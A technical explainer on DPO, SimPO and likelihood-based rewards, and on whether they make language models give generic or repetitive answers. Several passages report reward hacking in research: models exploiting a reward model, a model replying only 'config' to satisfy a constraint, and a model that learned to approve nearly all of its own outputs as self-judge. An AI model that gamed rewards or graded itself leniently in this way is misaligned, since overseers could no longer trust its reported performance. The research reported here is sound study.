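Likelihood can affect accuracy even when a question has only one right answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the gap may well be smaller in current models, but the result shows a bias towards probable text in a model that had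 already gone through preference training.

The biggest change has been in how far an ordinary sample is from the most probable output. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of options for the next token. They drew 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and compared plain language models with versions given further instruction and preference training. The further training made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

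Even a branching factor of 1.2 leaves about 83 million effective possibilities over 100 tokens, so the coin argument still applies to long answers. But sampling has far fewer likely options for each next word, and Yang and colleagues argue that this is why the decoding method makes less difference for such models. The branching factor measures how concentrated the probability is, and the answers it is concentrated on could be excellent and specific. Where they are dull, however, the remedies of 2015 and 2019 have fewer alternatives to select from, because they change how an answer is selected but not the model's distribution.

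## Do objectives that compare raw likelihoods favour generic answers?

Preference training changes the model's distribution itself, so if a loss favoured generic answers, better search or sampling could only partly undo the effect. The formulas suggest that raw-likelihood objectives such as SimPO tend to work against generic answers, even though they score a response by a quantity that includes its prior probability. When judges prefer a specific reply to a generic one that is more probable under the model, these objectives correct the model more strongly than DPO does. There is little evidence on whether models trained this way give more specific answers overall.

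### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best solution to the KL-regularised goal, which Rafailov and colleagues solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

A response has a high reward, on this reading, if the trained model makes it more probable than the reference model does. The term with Z(x) is too expensive to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and leaves a loss that needs nothing except preference pairs and two models:

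L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

Each training step raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on a weight, which is the probability, under the model's current scores, that the judge would prefer the rejected response. The weight is close to 0 if the scores strongly favour the chosen response and close to 1 if they strongly favour the rejected one. When training begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the weight is 0.5 for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

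### Losses without a reference model

SimPO removes the reference model and scores each response by its length-normalised likelihood:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|chosen|) log π(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|) log π(rejected|x) − γ )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the numbers of tokens, and γ is a margin, the extra lead the chosen response needs before the loss becomes small. One motive for dropping the reference model was speed, since training took about 20% less time than with an ordinary implementation of DPO. The other was that DPO trains on likelihoods relative to a reference model, but the finished model writes its answers without one. *SimPO* used β values of 2.0 or 2.5 and γ values from 0.3 to 1.6. These β values aren't comparable with the 0.05 or 0.1 common in DPO, because SimPO's β multiplies an average per token.

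Several other methods compare raw likelihoods, but most add a supervised term, −log π(chosen|x), which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response.

| Method | Score that it compares | Shape of the loss | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-likelihood relative to the reference model | Logistic | No |
| SimPO | β × length-normalised likelihood | Logistic, with margin γ | No |
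| RRHF | Length-normalised likelihood | Hinge | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | Log-likelihood of the whole response | Hinge, with a required gap | Yes |
| CPO | β × log-likelihood of the whole response | Logistic | Yes |
| ORPO | Log odds, from length-normalised likelihood | Logistic | Yes |

A hinge loss falls to zero once the chosen response is far enough ahead of the rejected one, while a logistic loss keeps shrinking without reaching zero. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) converts the length-normalised likelihood into a probability p and compares the odds, p/(1 − p), of the two responses. The supervised term dominates the loss, and the comparison had a weight of only 0.1 to 0.25 in the main runs.

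The supervised term in RRHF, CPO and ORPO is the same maximum-likelihood objective that trained the chatbots of the mid-2010s, so experiments with these methods mix its effects with those of the comparison. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses algebra to sort 33 preference methods into classes, and puts SimPO and ORPO in one class and DPO in another. But it describes ORPO without its supervised term, so ORPO's match with SimPO holds at most for the comparison term.

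### A reference model that treats all responses alike

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, worked out which goal the core of SimPO serves. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own responses and grows as the model spreads its probability more widely. The goal is then to maximise

average of r(x, y) + α × entropy of π

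where α sets the size of the bonus. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and its best solution is

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x). The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model as before, which leaves

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( α log π*(y₁|x) − α log π*(y₂|x) )

A model that fits this formula to preference pairs compares raw log-likelihoods. Length normalisation and the margin don't follow from the derivation, so Çağatan and Akgün add them separately. They justify length normalisation on the grounds that raw sums tend to reward manipulating length, and the margin as a fixed substitute for the reference model's contribution in DPO.

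The core of SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every possible response the same probability. This constant cancels out of the DPO loss, leaving only the raw likelihoods.

With a uniform reference, the response prior does not affect the best solution, so two replies that earn the same reward end up equally probable, however common one of them is in general. Under DPO's solution, by contrast, the generic reply to the tenant would keep its 18-nat lead.

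No real training run gets near the uniform solution, which would give gibberish the same prior weight as English. SimPO starts from a model that already writes good answers and moves in small steps. *SimPO* reports that the trained model stayed fairly close to the starting model without a penalty for moving away from it, and attributes this to the low learning rate, the diverse data and the robustness of large models. So some of the starting model's prior must survive SimPO as well, because training stops early.

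### The argument for a pull

Liao and colleagues base their case against raw likelihood on the Bayes decomposition, applied to the gap between the two responses in a pair:

log π(chosen|x) − log π(rejected|x) = [log π(x|chosen) − log π(x|rejected)] + [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)]

Liao and colleagues call the first bracket the relevance gap and the second the popularity bias. If the chosen response is boilerplate such as "That's a great question", the second bracket is large, and they conclude that the model learns to favour safe, uninformative responses. In their view, length normalisation doesn't fix this, but a reference model does. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two give a response nearly the same prior, and the priors cancel in DPO's ratio. This is their explanation for why DPO is robust to generic responses.

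The decomposition is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The RMiPO paper was criticising methods that set the margin γ for each pair from the likelihood gap, where popularity does contaminate the signal; RMiPO itself sets the margin by PMI. In plain SimPO the margin is constant, and the likelihood gap serves as the model's prediction of what the judge chose. The judge's label determines the direction of the update, so if the judge picks the specific reply, the model moves towards it, however popular the generic one is. Popularity changes only the size of the step. A score that overrates generic replies will mispredict the pairs in which a specific reply won, and the loss makes larger corrections for larger errors.

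The cancellation in DPO also has a drawback that the argument leaves out. Because it removes the prior from the score, nothing in the loss works to remove the prior from the model. This is visible in Liao and colleagues' version of the DPO loss, a raw-likelihood loss whose margin is β times the reference model's log-likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the specific reply to the tenant is the chosen one, that gap is −18 nats and the margin at β = 0.05 is −0.9, so the baseline for the loss is an 18-nat deficit.

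### The tenant's deposit under both losses

In the invented figures for the deposit question, the generic reply had a length-normalised log-likelihood of −1.2 and the specific one −1.5, so at β = 2 SimPO scores them at −2.4 and −3.0. The weight on a pair is 1 − σ(score difference − γ). The results below are derived from the loss formulas, not from an experiment.

| At the start of training | SimPO, γ = 0 | SimPO, γ = 1 | DPO |
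|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if judges choose the specific reply | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Weight if judges choose the generic reply | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of judges who must choose the generic reply before the average update favours it | 65% | 58% | 50% |

SimPO makes a larger update when the judge's choice goes against the prior than when the choice agrees with it. If judges are evenly split on this pair, the average SimPO update moves the model towards the specific reply, while DPO's updates cancel out. Adding a margin reduces this asymmetry but doesn't remove it, because the margin increases the weight on both kinds of label.

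The difference lasts beyond the first step. Suppose the specific reply is the chosen one and training makes the two replies equally likely. By then, DPO's weight at β = 0.1 has dropped from 0.50 to 0.14. When the replies are equally likely per token, SimPO's weight is 0.50 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 1.

DPO and SimPO also have different targets. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) expresses DPO's target odds between two responses as the reference model's odds multiplied by the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of judges prefer the specific reply, DPO with β = 0.05 reaches its target while the generic reply is still about 20,000 times as likely. SimPO with β = 2 and no margin reaches its target when the specific reply's average log-probability per token is 0.2 nats higher. The specific reply could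 still be less probable as a whole, since it is twice as long.

Many datasets contain only one label for each pair. In that case neither loss has a finite target, because both keep falling as the margin in favour of the chosen response grows. The final model then depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

### What the calculation leaves out

An 18-nat gap may be larger than most real ones. In one of the two set-ups in *SimPO*, a single model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. Two answers from the same model will often have similar priors. Liao and colleagues found that the likelihood gaps in a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue clustered near zero for two base models. Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference model's gaps stayed within a narrow range while they trained a small model with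 DPO, although they plotted batch averages, which can hide large gaps in single pairs. When the gap is small, SimPO without a margin and DPO begin with almost the same weights.

The calculation also covers only two strings, but a model can hedge in many other ways. An update that makes "It depends on your contract and on local law" less likely might also make similar evasions less likely, or it might shift probability to them. The loss formula doesn't determine which happens. A related effect, called likelihood displacement, can even lower the probability of the chosen response.

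Nor does the sum account for judges who favour familiar wording. Both losses would pass that bias on to the model.

Finally, training may sharpen the distribution, making responses that were already likely even more likely. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In a separate experiment, a version of DPO that limits how much training can favour the chosen response over the rejected one produced up to 35% fewer such errors than standard DPO. These errors were confident wrong facts rather than generic answers, but the result suggests that DPO's reference model doesn't prevent sharpening, and that sharpening is therefore not limited to objectives that compare raw likelihoods.

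### SimPO's results

The experiments in *SimPO* confirm the algebra's prediction that DPO can satisfy its loss while the rejected response remains more probable per token. After training with DPO, the chosen response had the higher length-normalised likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. Even among the pairs that DPO's own score ranked correctly, the rejected response had the higher length-normalised likelihood in almost half. These figures don't measure how often those rejected responses were generic.

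The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. The first column gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers trained from the base version, and the second for the developer's instruction-tuned Mistral.

| Training | Mistral, base version | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
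|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |

SimPO also beat DPO on two Llama 3 models, by about 4 points each. A version of Gemma 2 trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. A model that relied on stock phrases would presumably have lost many of these comparisons. But a judge's preference is only indirect evidence about specificity, since fluent, well-organised boilerplate can also win votes.

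The last row of the table is the most informative here because SimPO without length normalisation is closest to the maximum-entropy core. It scored worse than DPO on both models because it produced long, repetitive text. On new pairs, the correlation between a response's length and its length-normalised likelihood was 0.82 for this version, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The repetitive text resembles the loops of greedy search more than the "I don't know" of the early chatbots. It was predictable, but there is no sign that it would have fitted many different prompts.

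A raw-likelihood loss doesn't necessarily make the chosen responses more likely either. It rewards widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which can happen when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. In *SimPO*, as the margin grew, the average likelihood of the chosen responses tended to fall, while quality improved at first and then declined.

### Too much likelihood, and too little

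In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in more detail. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using three losses: DPO, a variant called IPO that aims for a fixed gap, and a hinge loss on length-normalised likelihoods. The hinge loss compares raw likelihoods, but they added a separate term that keeps the chosen response more likely than it is under the reference model. They tried six settings of each loss and had a reward model compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

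The best models were in the middle of the range, both for how likely they made the chosen responses and for how unlikely they made the rejected ones. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relation between likelihood and quality about 25% better than a straight line. Shi and colleagues call the excess likelihood over-optimisation. It resembles the likelihood trap in GPT-2's continuations, but here the likelihood is that of fixed reference answers, not of the model's own text.

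Within each loss, models that gave the chosen responses lower likelihood used a wider range of word sequences across prompts, while models that gave them higher likelihood did better on two tests of factual recall. If high likelihood goes with less varied wording, training that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses might make a model's responses less varied. The supervised term in CPO and ORPO fits that description better than the comparison itself does. Shi and colleagues tested such a term alongside DPO and found that it made little difference to performance when it failed to change the likelihoods, and that the model could still overshoot when it did change them.

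Pushing the likelihood too low caused a different failure, which depended on the loss. With DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most probable next tokens first rose and then fell, often at about the point where answer quality began to decline. With the hinge loss, the only one in the study that compares raw likelihoods, that entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' total probability fell. The output therefore became more random, which is the opposite of falling back on stock replies. Shi and colleagues warn that such flat distributions can lead a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. Their measures are based on word sequences and token probabilities, though, so a model could score well on both by paraphrasing "it depends" in many ways.

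### Online training with an entropy bonus

SimPO is an offline method, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of pairs. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether the corresponding goal also works online, where the model writes new responses during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the results with reference summaries. The reward was

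r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

The second term is the entropy bonus, divided by length so that the model can't earn more simply by writing more.

The models often over-optimised, exploiting the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three sizes did so quickly. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at every setting tested, including much lower learning rates, and never beat the model it started from. The same model trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with an ordinary KL penalty. The smallest model improved at 10⁻⁷, but it improved just as much with the bonus set to zero.

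Çağatan and Akgün attribute the instability to the entropy bonus, which does not pull the model back towards its reference. A KL penalty does, because it grows as the model drifts away, whereas the entropy bonus increases whenever the model writes text to which it assigns low probability. In their runs, the bonus rose alongside over-optimisation. Reversing its sign to reward probable text prevented the smallest model from collapsing at the higher learning rate, but no setting gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement. They ran each configuration only once, so the differences between model sizes may partly be due to chance.

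These failures are a warning about training without a reference model, but they are not evidence that such training favours generic answers, because the bonus rewards improbable text. In the deposit example, it would give the specific reply 0.3β more than the generic one. Çağatan and Akgün think SimPO avoids the problem offline because the fixed data and fixed margin limit how far the model can drift.

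### The closest thing to a direct comparison

A good test would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs, one with DPO and one with SimPO, and measure the PMI of their answers. No such comparison has turned up, nor has one of how varied the two methods' answers are. The nearest substitute is a small experiment by Hong and colleagues, who compared ORPO with DPO on 160 prompts. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured per-input and across-input diversity by the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where lower similarity means more variety.

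| Model and training | Similarity within a prompt | Similarity across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2, DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama 2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

ORPO's answers to any one prompt were more alike than DPO's, but its answers to different prompts were less alike. A drift towards boilerplate should have made both sets of answers more alike. Hong and colleagues read the result as a sign that ORPO's answers are more specific to the instruction, and it is the most direct evidence available against a pull towards generic answers.

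However, this is weak evidence about raw likelihood. ORPO's supervised term had most of the weight in its loss, and only the DPO models had a separate stage of supervised training. The DPO models also performed poorly. On AlpacaEval 2, the Phi-2 version won 0.8% of its comparisons, against 6.4% for ORPO, and Hong and colleagues report that they could not evaluate the Llama 2 version's output at all. A model that barely follows instructions may give similar answers to different prompts for reasons unrelated to the reference model.

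## What happens when likelihood itself is the reward?

When likelihood is the reward, training raises the probability of responses based on the model's existing probabilities rather than a judge's label. In experiments, a little of this training often improves answers to mathematics problems, but too much ruins them, usually by making the text very short or very repetitive. None of these experiments measured PMI, so they are better evidence about predictable answers than about generic ones.

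### The power formula

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). If the reward is λ log π_ref(y|x), where λ is the weight on likelihood, the exponential turns into a power:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp[(λ/β) log π_ref(y|x)] / Z(x) = π_ref(y|x)^(1 + λ/β) / Z(x)

Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove this for λ = 1 in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) derives the same family of distributions. Any power above 1 sharpens the model's distribution. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When λ = β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the second row of the table.

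| λ/β | Power | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| No KL penalty | Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the KL penalty, training pushes the model to put all its probability on the most probable response. This is the response that an exact search would return, which for translation models was often the empty string.

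The power multiplies every gap in log-likelihood by the same factor. In the tenant's deposit example, a power of 2 widens the generic reply's lead from 18 nats to 36. If the specific reply had been ahead, its lead would have doubled too, so the formula does not inherently favor generic text.

Stock phrases do have an indirect advantage, because they have few competing wordings. Suppose "It depends" has a probability of 1%, and a million equally likely specific replies share the other 99%. Squaring the probability of each whole response and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the stock phrase to 99%, because squaring shrinks tiny probabilities far more than it shrinks 1%. Lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately, could do the reverse. If one opening word led to the stock phrase and another led to all the specific replies, squaring token by token would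 cut the stock phrase to 0.01%. Tomihari and Sato prove in general that, compared with token-by-token sharpening, sharpening whole responses penalises tokens that leave many continuations open.

Length normalisation changes which response scores highest. Sequence likelihood tends to be highest for a short text, while length-normalised likelihood is highest for the text whose tokens are easiest to predict on average, which may be a repetitive loop like those greedy search produces. A 200-token loop with an average log-likelihood of −0.4 per token has a total of −80, far below the generic reply's −12, but its per-token average is higher than the reply's −1.2.

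The formula applies when a frozen model supplies the likelihoods. If the reward is instead the trained model's own current likelihood, it grows as the model becomes more confident. The same algebra then gives a power of β/(β − λ) when λ is smaller than β; otherwise, the model collapses onto a single response. At λ = β/2, the power is 2, compared with 1.5 for a frozen model. A KL penalty that keeps sharpening moderate with a frozen likelihood may therefore be too weak when the likelihood changes during training.

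### Sharpening as self-improvement

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, make a serious case for sharpening, which trains a model on its own evaluations of its responses. They observe that models are often better at verifying responses than at producing them, so this training could make good responses that were once hard to find come up in an ordinary sample. It adds no information to the model, but it saves the computation of searching for a good response each time. When the evaluation is log-likelihood, a fully sharpened model gives nearly all its probability to the response that was most likely before training, for nearly every prompt.

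Whether that response is any good depends on how likelihood relates to quality. Tomihari and Sato show that raising the power slightly improves average quality if the two have positive covariance under the sharpened distribution, meaning that the likelier responses the model now gives tend to be better. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar test for questions with right and wrong answers, based on whether the right ones have the higher average log-likelihood. The condition can hold at first and fail later, because sharpening changes which responses the model gives. Specificity works the same way. Sharpening raises average PMI only while likelier responses tend to have higher PMI, which is not the case for the two deposit replies.

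Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained small instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems with the starting model's log-likelihood as the only reward and no KL penalty. The table gives the share of problems solved on Math-500, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 58.3% |
| Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | 40.9% | 63.5% |
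| Likelihood reward, end of training | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| Likelihood reward with fixed length, end of training | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Reward for correct answers, end of training | 51.5% | 66.9% |

In the fixed-length version, training scored every response over the same number of tokens, so a model could not increase its reward by stopping early. This prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that brevity was the main cause. With a third model, the reward kept rising while responses shortened and accuracy fell, so the optimiser was working properly and the problem was the reward itself.

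Training towards a distribution with a finite power did not always work either. When Mittal and colleagues used a power of 2, Qwen2.5 finished at 61.3% but Llama finished at 17.6%.

### A likelihood bonus for open-ended requests

Mathematics problems leave little room for an answer like "it depends". *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test on open-ended requests. It studies prompts that combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Developers often train models using only the result of that check, which doesn't measure whether the response answers the request.

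Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to identify what this reward omits. For a request x and constraints c, the best response maximises

log p(c|y, x) + log p(y|x)

The program's result represents the first term, but nothing in the reward represents the second. The obvious fix is to add a likelihood bonus. The bonus tested was the response's length-normalised likelihood under the frozen reference model, given the request without its constraints, exponentiated and multiplied by 0.1. A response earned it only if it satisfied at least one constraint. Qwen3-1.7B was trained with this bonus and tested on IFBench, a benchmark of prompts with such constraints, where GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10.

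| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-likelihood per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without its lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without its upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

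The bonus raised likelihood, but quality fell by half. The share of unique token pairs dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. Longer texts repeat more pairs, but length alone probably can't explain so large a drop. The model had learned to write long, repetitive text rather than short, cautious replies, as one would expect from a length-normalised reward.

Even a likelihood bonus of at most 0.1 can do this, because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When all the responses satisfy the constraints equally well, the bonus alone determines which ones training reinforces, however small it is.

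The constraint reward alone caused the opposite failure, in which likelihood collapsed and the answers became nearly empty. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The trained model replied only "config", which satisfied the constraint. That reply is very improbable given the request but barely informative, so an answer with low likelihood is not necessarily specific. The same pattern appears in public models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version with further reinforcement learning met more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers, with lower likelihood.

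### CALIF's bounded region

CALIF, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the reference model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. The length-normalised likelihoods of these responses, given the request alone, set the bounds of the range. The lower bound comes from the constrained response and represents how well the model already answered the request under the constraints. The upper bound comes from the unconstrained response, on the view that a response needn't be more probable than the model's natural answer.

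A response earns a fixed bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood is within the bounds and it satisfies at least one constraint. A response below the lower bound keeps its constraint reward but gets no bonus, and one above the upper bound gets no reward at all. Because the bonus is fixed, a response within the bounds gains nothing by becoming more predictable.

Without the lower bound, the model went back to giving very short, improbable answers, and without the upper bound, its answers grew longer and worse. Across five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised the average share of constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality about the same, at 4.59 against 4.51. Training with the constraint reward alone raised the share to 44.9% but lowered quality to 2.96. CALIF therefore maintains quality but achieves less than half of that gain in constraints met.

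Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than CALIF. Yoon and colleagues raised the KL coefficient in ordinary constraint training from 0.001 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to its pre-training level of 3.98, but the share of constraints met was only 23.0%, up from 22.2% before training. CALIF reached 28.8% at the same quality. This is probably because the KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model's answers to the full prompt, including the changes needed to satisfy the constraints, while CALIF only requires the response to remain a plausible answer to the request. Yoon and colleagues did not test whether a stronger KL penalty would stop the repetition caused by the direct likelihood bonus.

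Likelihood is also an indirect measure of quality. When Yoon and colleagues replaced it with a larger model's quality scores, the trained models' answers to IFBench were rated higher than CALIF's in both set-ups (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95). The larger model's scores were based on the same instructions as the final ratings, which favoured the models trained on them. CALIF did better on most of the other measures and needed no separate judge.

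### The model's own confidence

Several recent methods reward a model for being confident, in the hope that confident answers are more often right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems without using the correct answers.

| Reward | What earns more | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
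| Probability | A higher probability for the whole response | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A higher length-normalised likelihood | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Less uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform, on average | Slow decline |
| Majority voting | A final answer that agrees with most other samples | Slow decline |

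Despite its name, trajectory-level entropy is the length-normalised likelihood under the model being trained. Rewarding it made responses repetitive, as the bonus did in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding the unnormalised probability made them short, as in Mittal and colleagues' work.

The pattern has exceptions. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that confidence rewards made responses to programming tasks both shorter and more repetitive. Within 100 training steps, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and a measure of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030. With a reward for correct programs, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens and repetition hardly changed.

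He and colleagues found that accuracy typically rose and then fell. Tuning delayed the fall, but training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. They also used the length-normalised reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that was right or wrong.

When the reward is based on majority voting, training can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. On four problems, the most common answer started with between 7% and 15% of the probability and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. The reward depends only on the final answer, whatever its wording, so a stock phrase gains nothing from having few paraphrases, but training can still entrench a common mistake.

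The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions under which entropy rewards are informative. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness. The second condition is much harder to check for a tenant's question than for a mathematics problem.

Self-generated rewards can also fail without any likelihood term. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model using its own yes-or-no verdicts on whether it had followed instructions. The model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% as it learned to approve almost all of its own responses. Because this failure came from lenient judging, it is not evidence about the effect of rewarding high-probability text.

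### Likelihood under a second model

A model can't raise its reward just by becoming more confident if another model supplies the likelihoods. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) rewards a response for being probable under a separate, frozen model. Gorbett and Shirazi trained six models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on general requests, and in most cases the reward came from a more capable model from another family.

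Two AI judges compared the trained models with their starting versions on 805 prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. One trained model won 44.0% against the same model trained with DPO. Gorbett and Shirazi describe that as matching DPO, although the DPO version won more often.

They then trained the same small Qwen model with rewards from different sources. The trained model won 70.0% of comparisons with its starting version when the best second model supplied the likelihoods, 63.0% when a copy of the starting model did, and 55.8% when a network with random weights did. A capable second model clearly helps, but the random-weights result suggests that part of the improvement has little to do with what the likelihoods measure.

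Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse and no drift towards the second model's style, but they did not train for long enough to rule these out. In theory the danger remains. With a KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × π_second(y|x)^(λ/β)

and without one, all the probability goes to the second model's favourite response. Two models that learned from similar text may well share a fondness for the same stock phrases. On the other hand, a capable model can find empty text surprising. In an example that Gorbett and Shirazi give, the second model's average surprise per token was 3.4 for a vacuous answer and 0.6 for a thoughtful one.

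### Rewards for a known correct answer

Some methods that sound similar reward a different likelihood. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, study models that write out their reasoning z before giving an answer. The reward is

log π(a*|x, z)

where a* is a reference answer from the dataset. The model can't earn more by switching to an answer that it finds more probable, because the answer is fixed. It can only find reasoning that makes a* more likely, or learn to predict a* better.

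Among related methods, VeriFree rewards the probability of the whole reference answer, and RLPR rewards the average probability of its tokens. On short mathematics answers, these methods and the log-probability reward all did about as well as training with a reward for correct answers. When it always chose the most probable next token, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 17.1% to 43.3% on the MATH benchmark with the log-probability reward, and to 42.7% with the reward for correct answers. When the model instead sampled from its predicted probabilities, the log-probability version scored 34.7%, against 41.4% for the version trained on correct answers.

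Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a log-probability reward heavily penalizes a model for assigning almost no probability to the reference answer. As a result, the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which is nearly the opposite of sharpening. Knowing only that a method uses "likelihood as a reward" is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

Long answers caused other problems. The probability of reproducing a whole proof word for word is close to zero, so the VeriFree reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from. The log-probability reward worked, but the reasoning nearly vanished. In one run on proofs, it shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting, and the model predicted the reference answers about as well as a model trained on them directly. Longer reasoning was initially correlated with a lower probability for the reference answer,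 which probably led the model to shorten its reasoning. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented this but made the results worse.

*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a further weakness in these rewards. As reasoning grows longer, the probability of the reference answer depends less on whether the reasoning reached the right conclusion. This shrinks the differences between rewards that GRPO learns from. Choosing prompts less prone to this problem and penalising needlessly long reasoning improved on RLPR by up to 4 percentage points on six of seven benchmarks.

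A fixed target prevents the model from choosing an easier answer, but the target may still be generic. If the reference replies in a dataset often include "it depends", a model rewarded for their likelihood will learn to say it too, just as the chatbots of 2015 learned to say "I don't know" from film subtitles.

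## Where does probability go when a rejected answer is pushed down?

Both SimPO and DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely. In the tenant's deposit example, with the specific reply chosen and the generic one rejected, training might lower the specific reply's log-likelihood from −30 to −40 and the generic reply's from −12 to −42. At β = 0.1, the difference between the DPO scores is then 0.1 × (−10 + 30) = 2. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen reply is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

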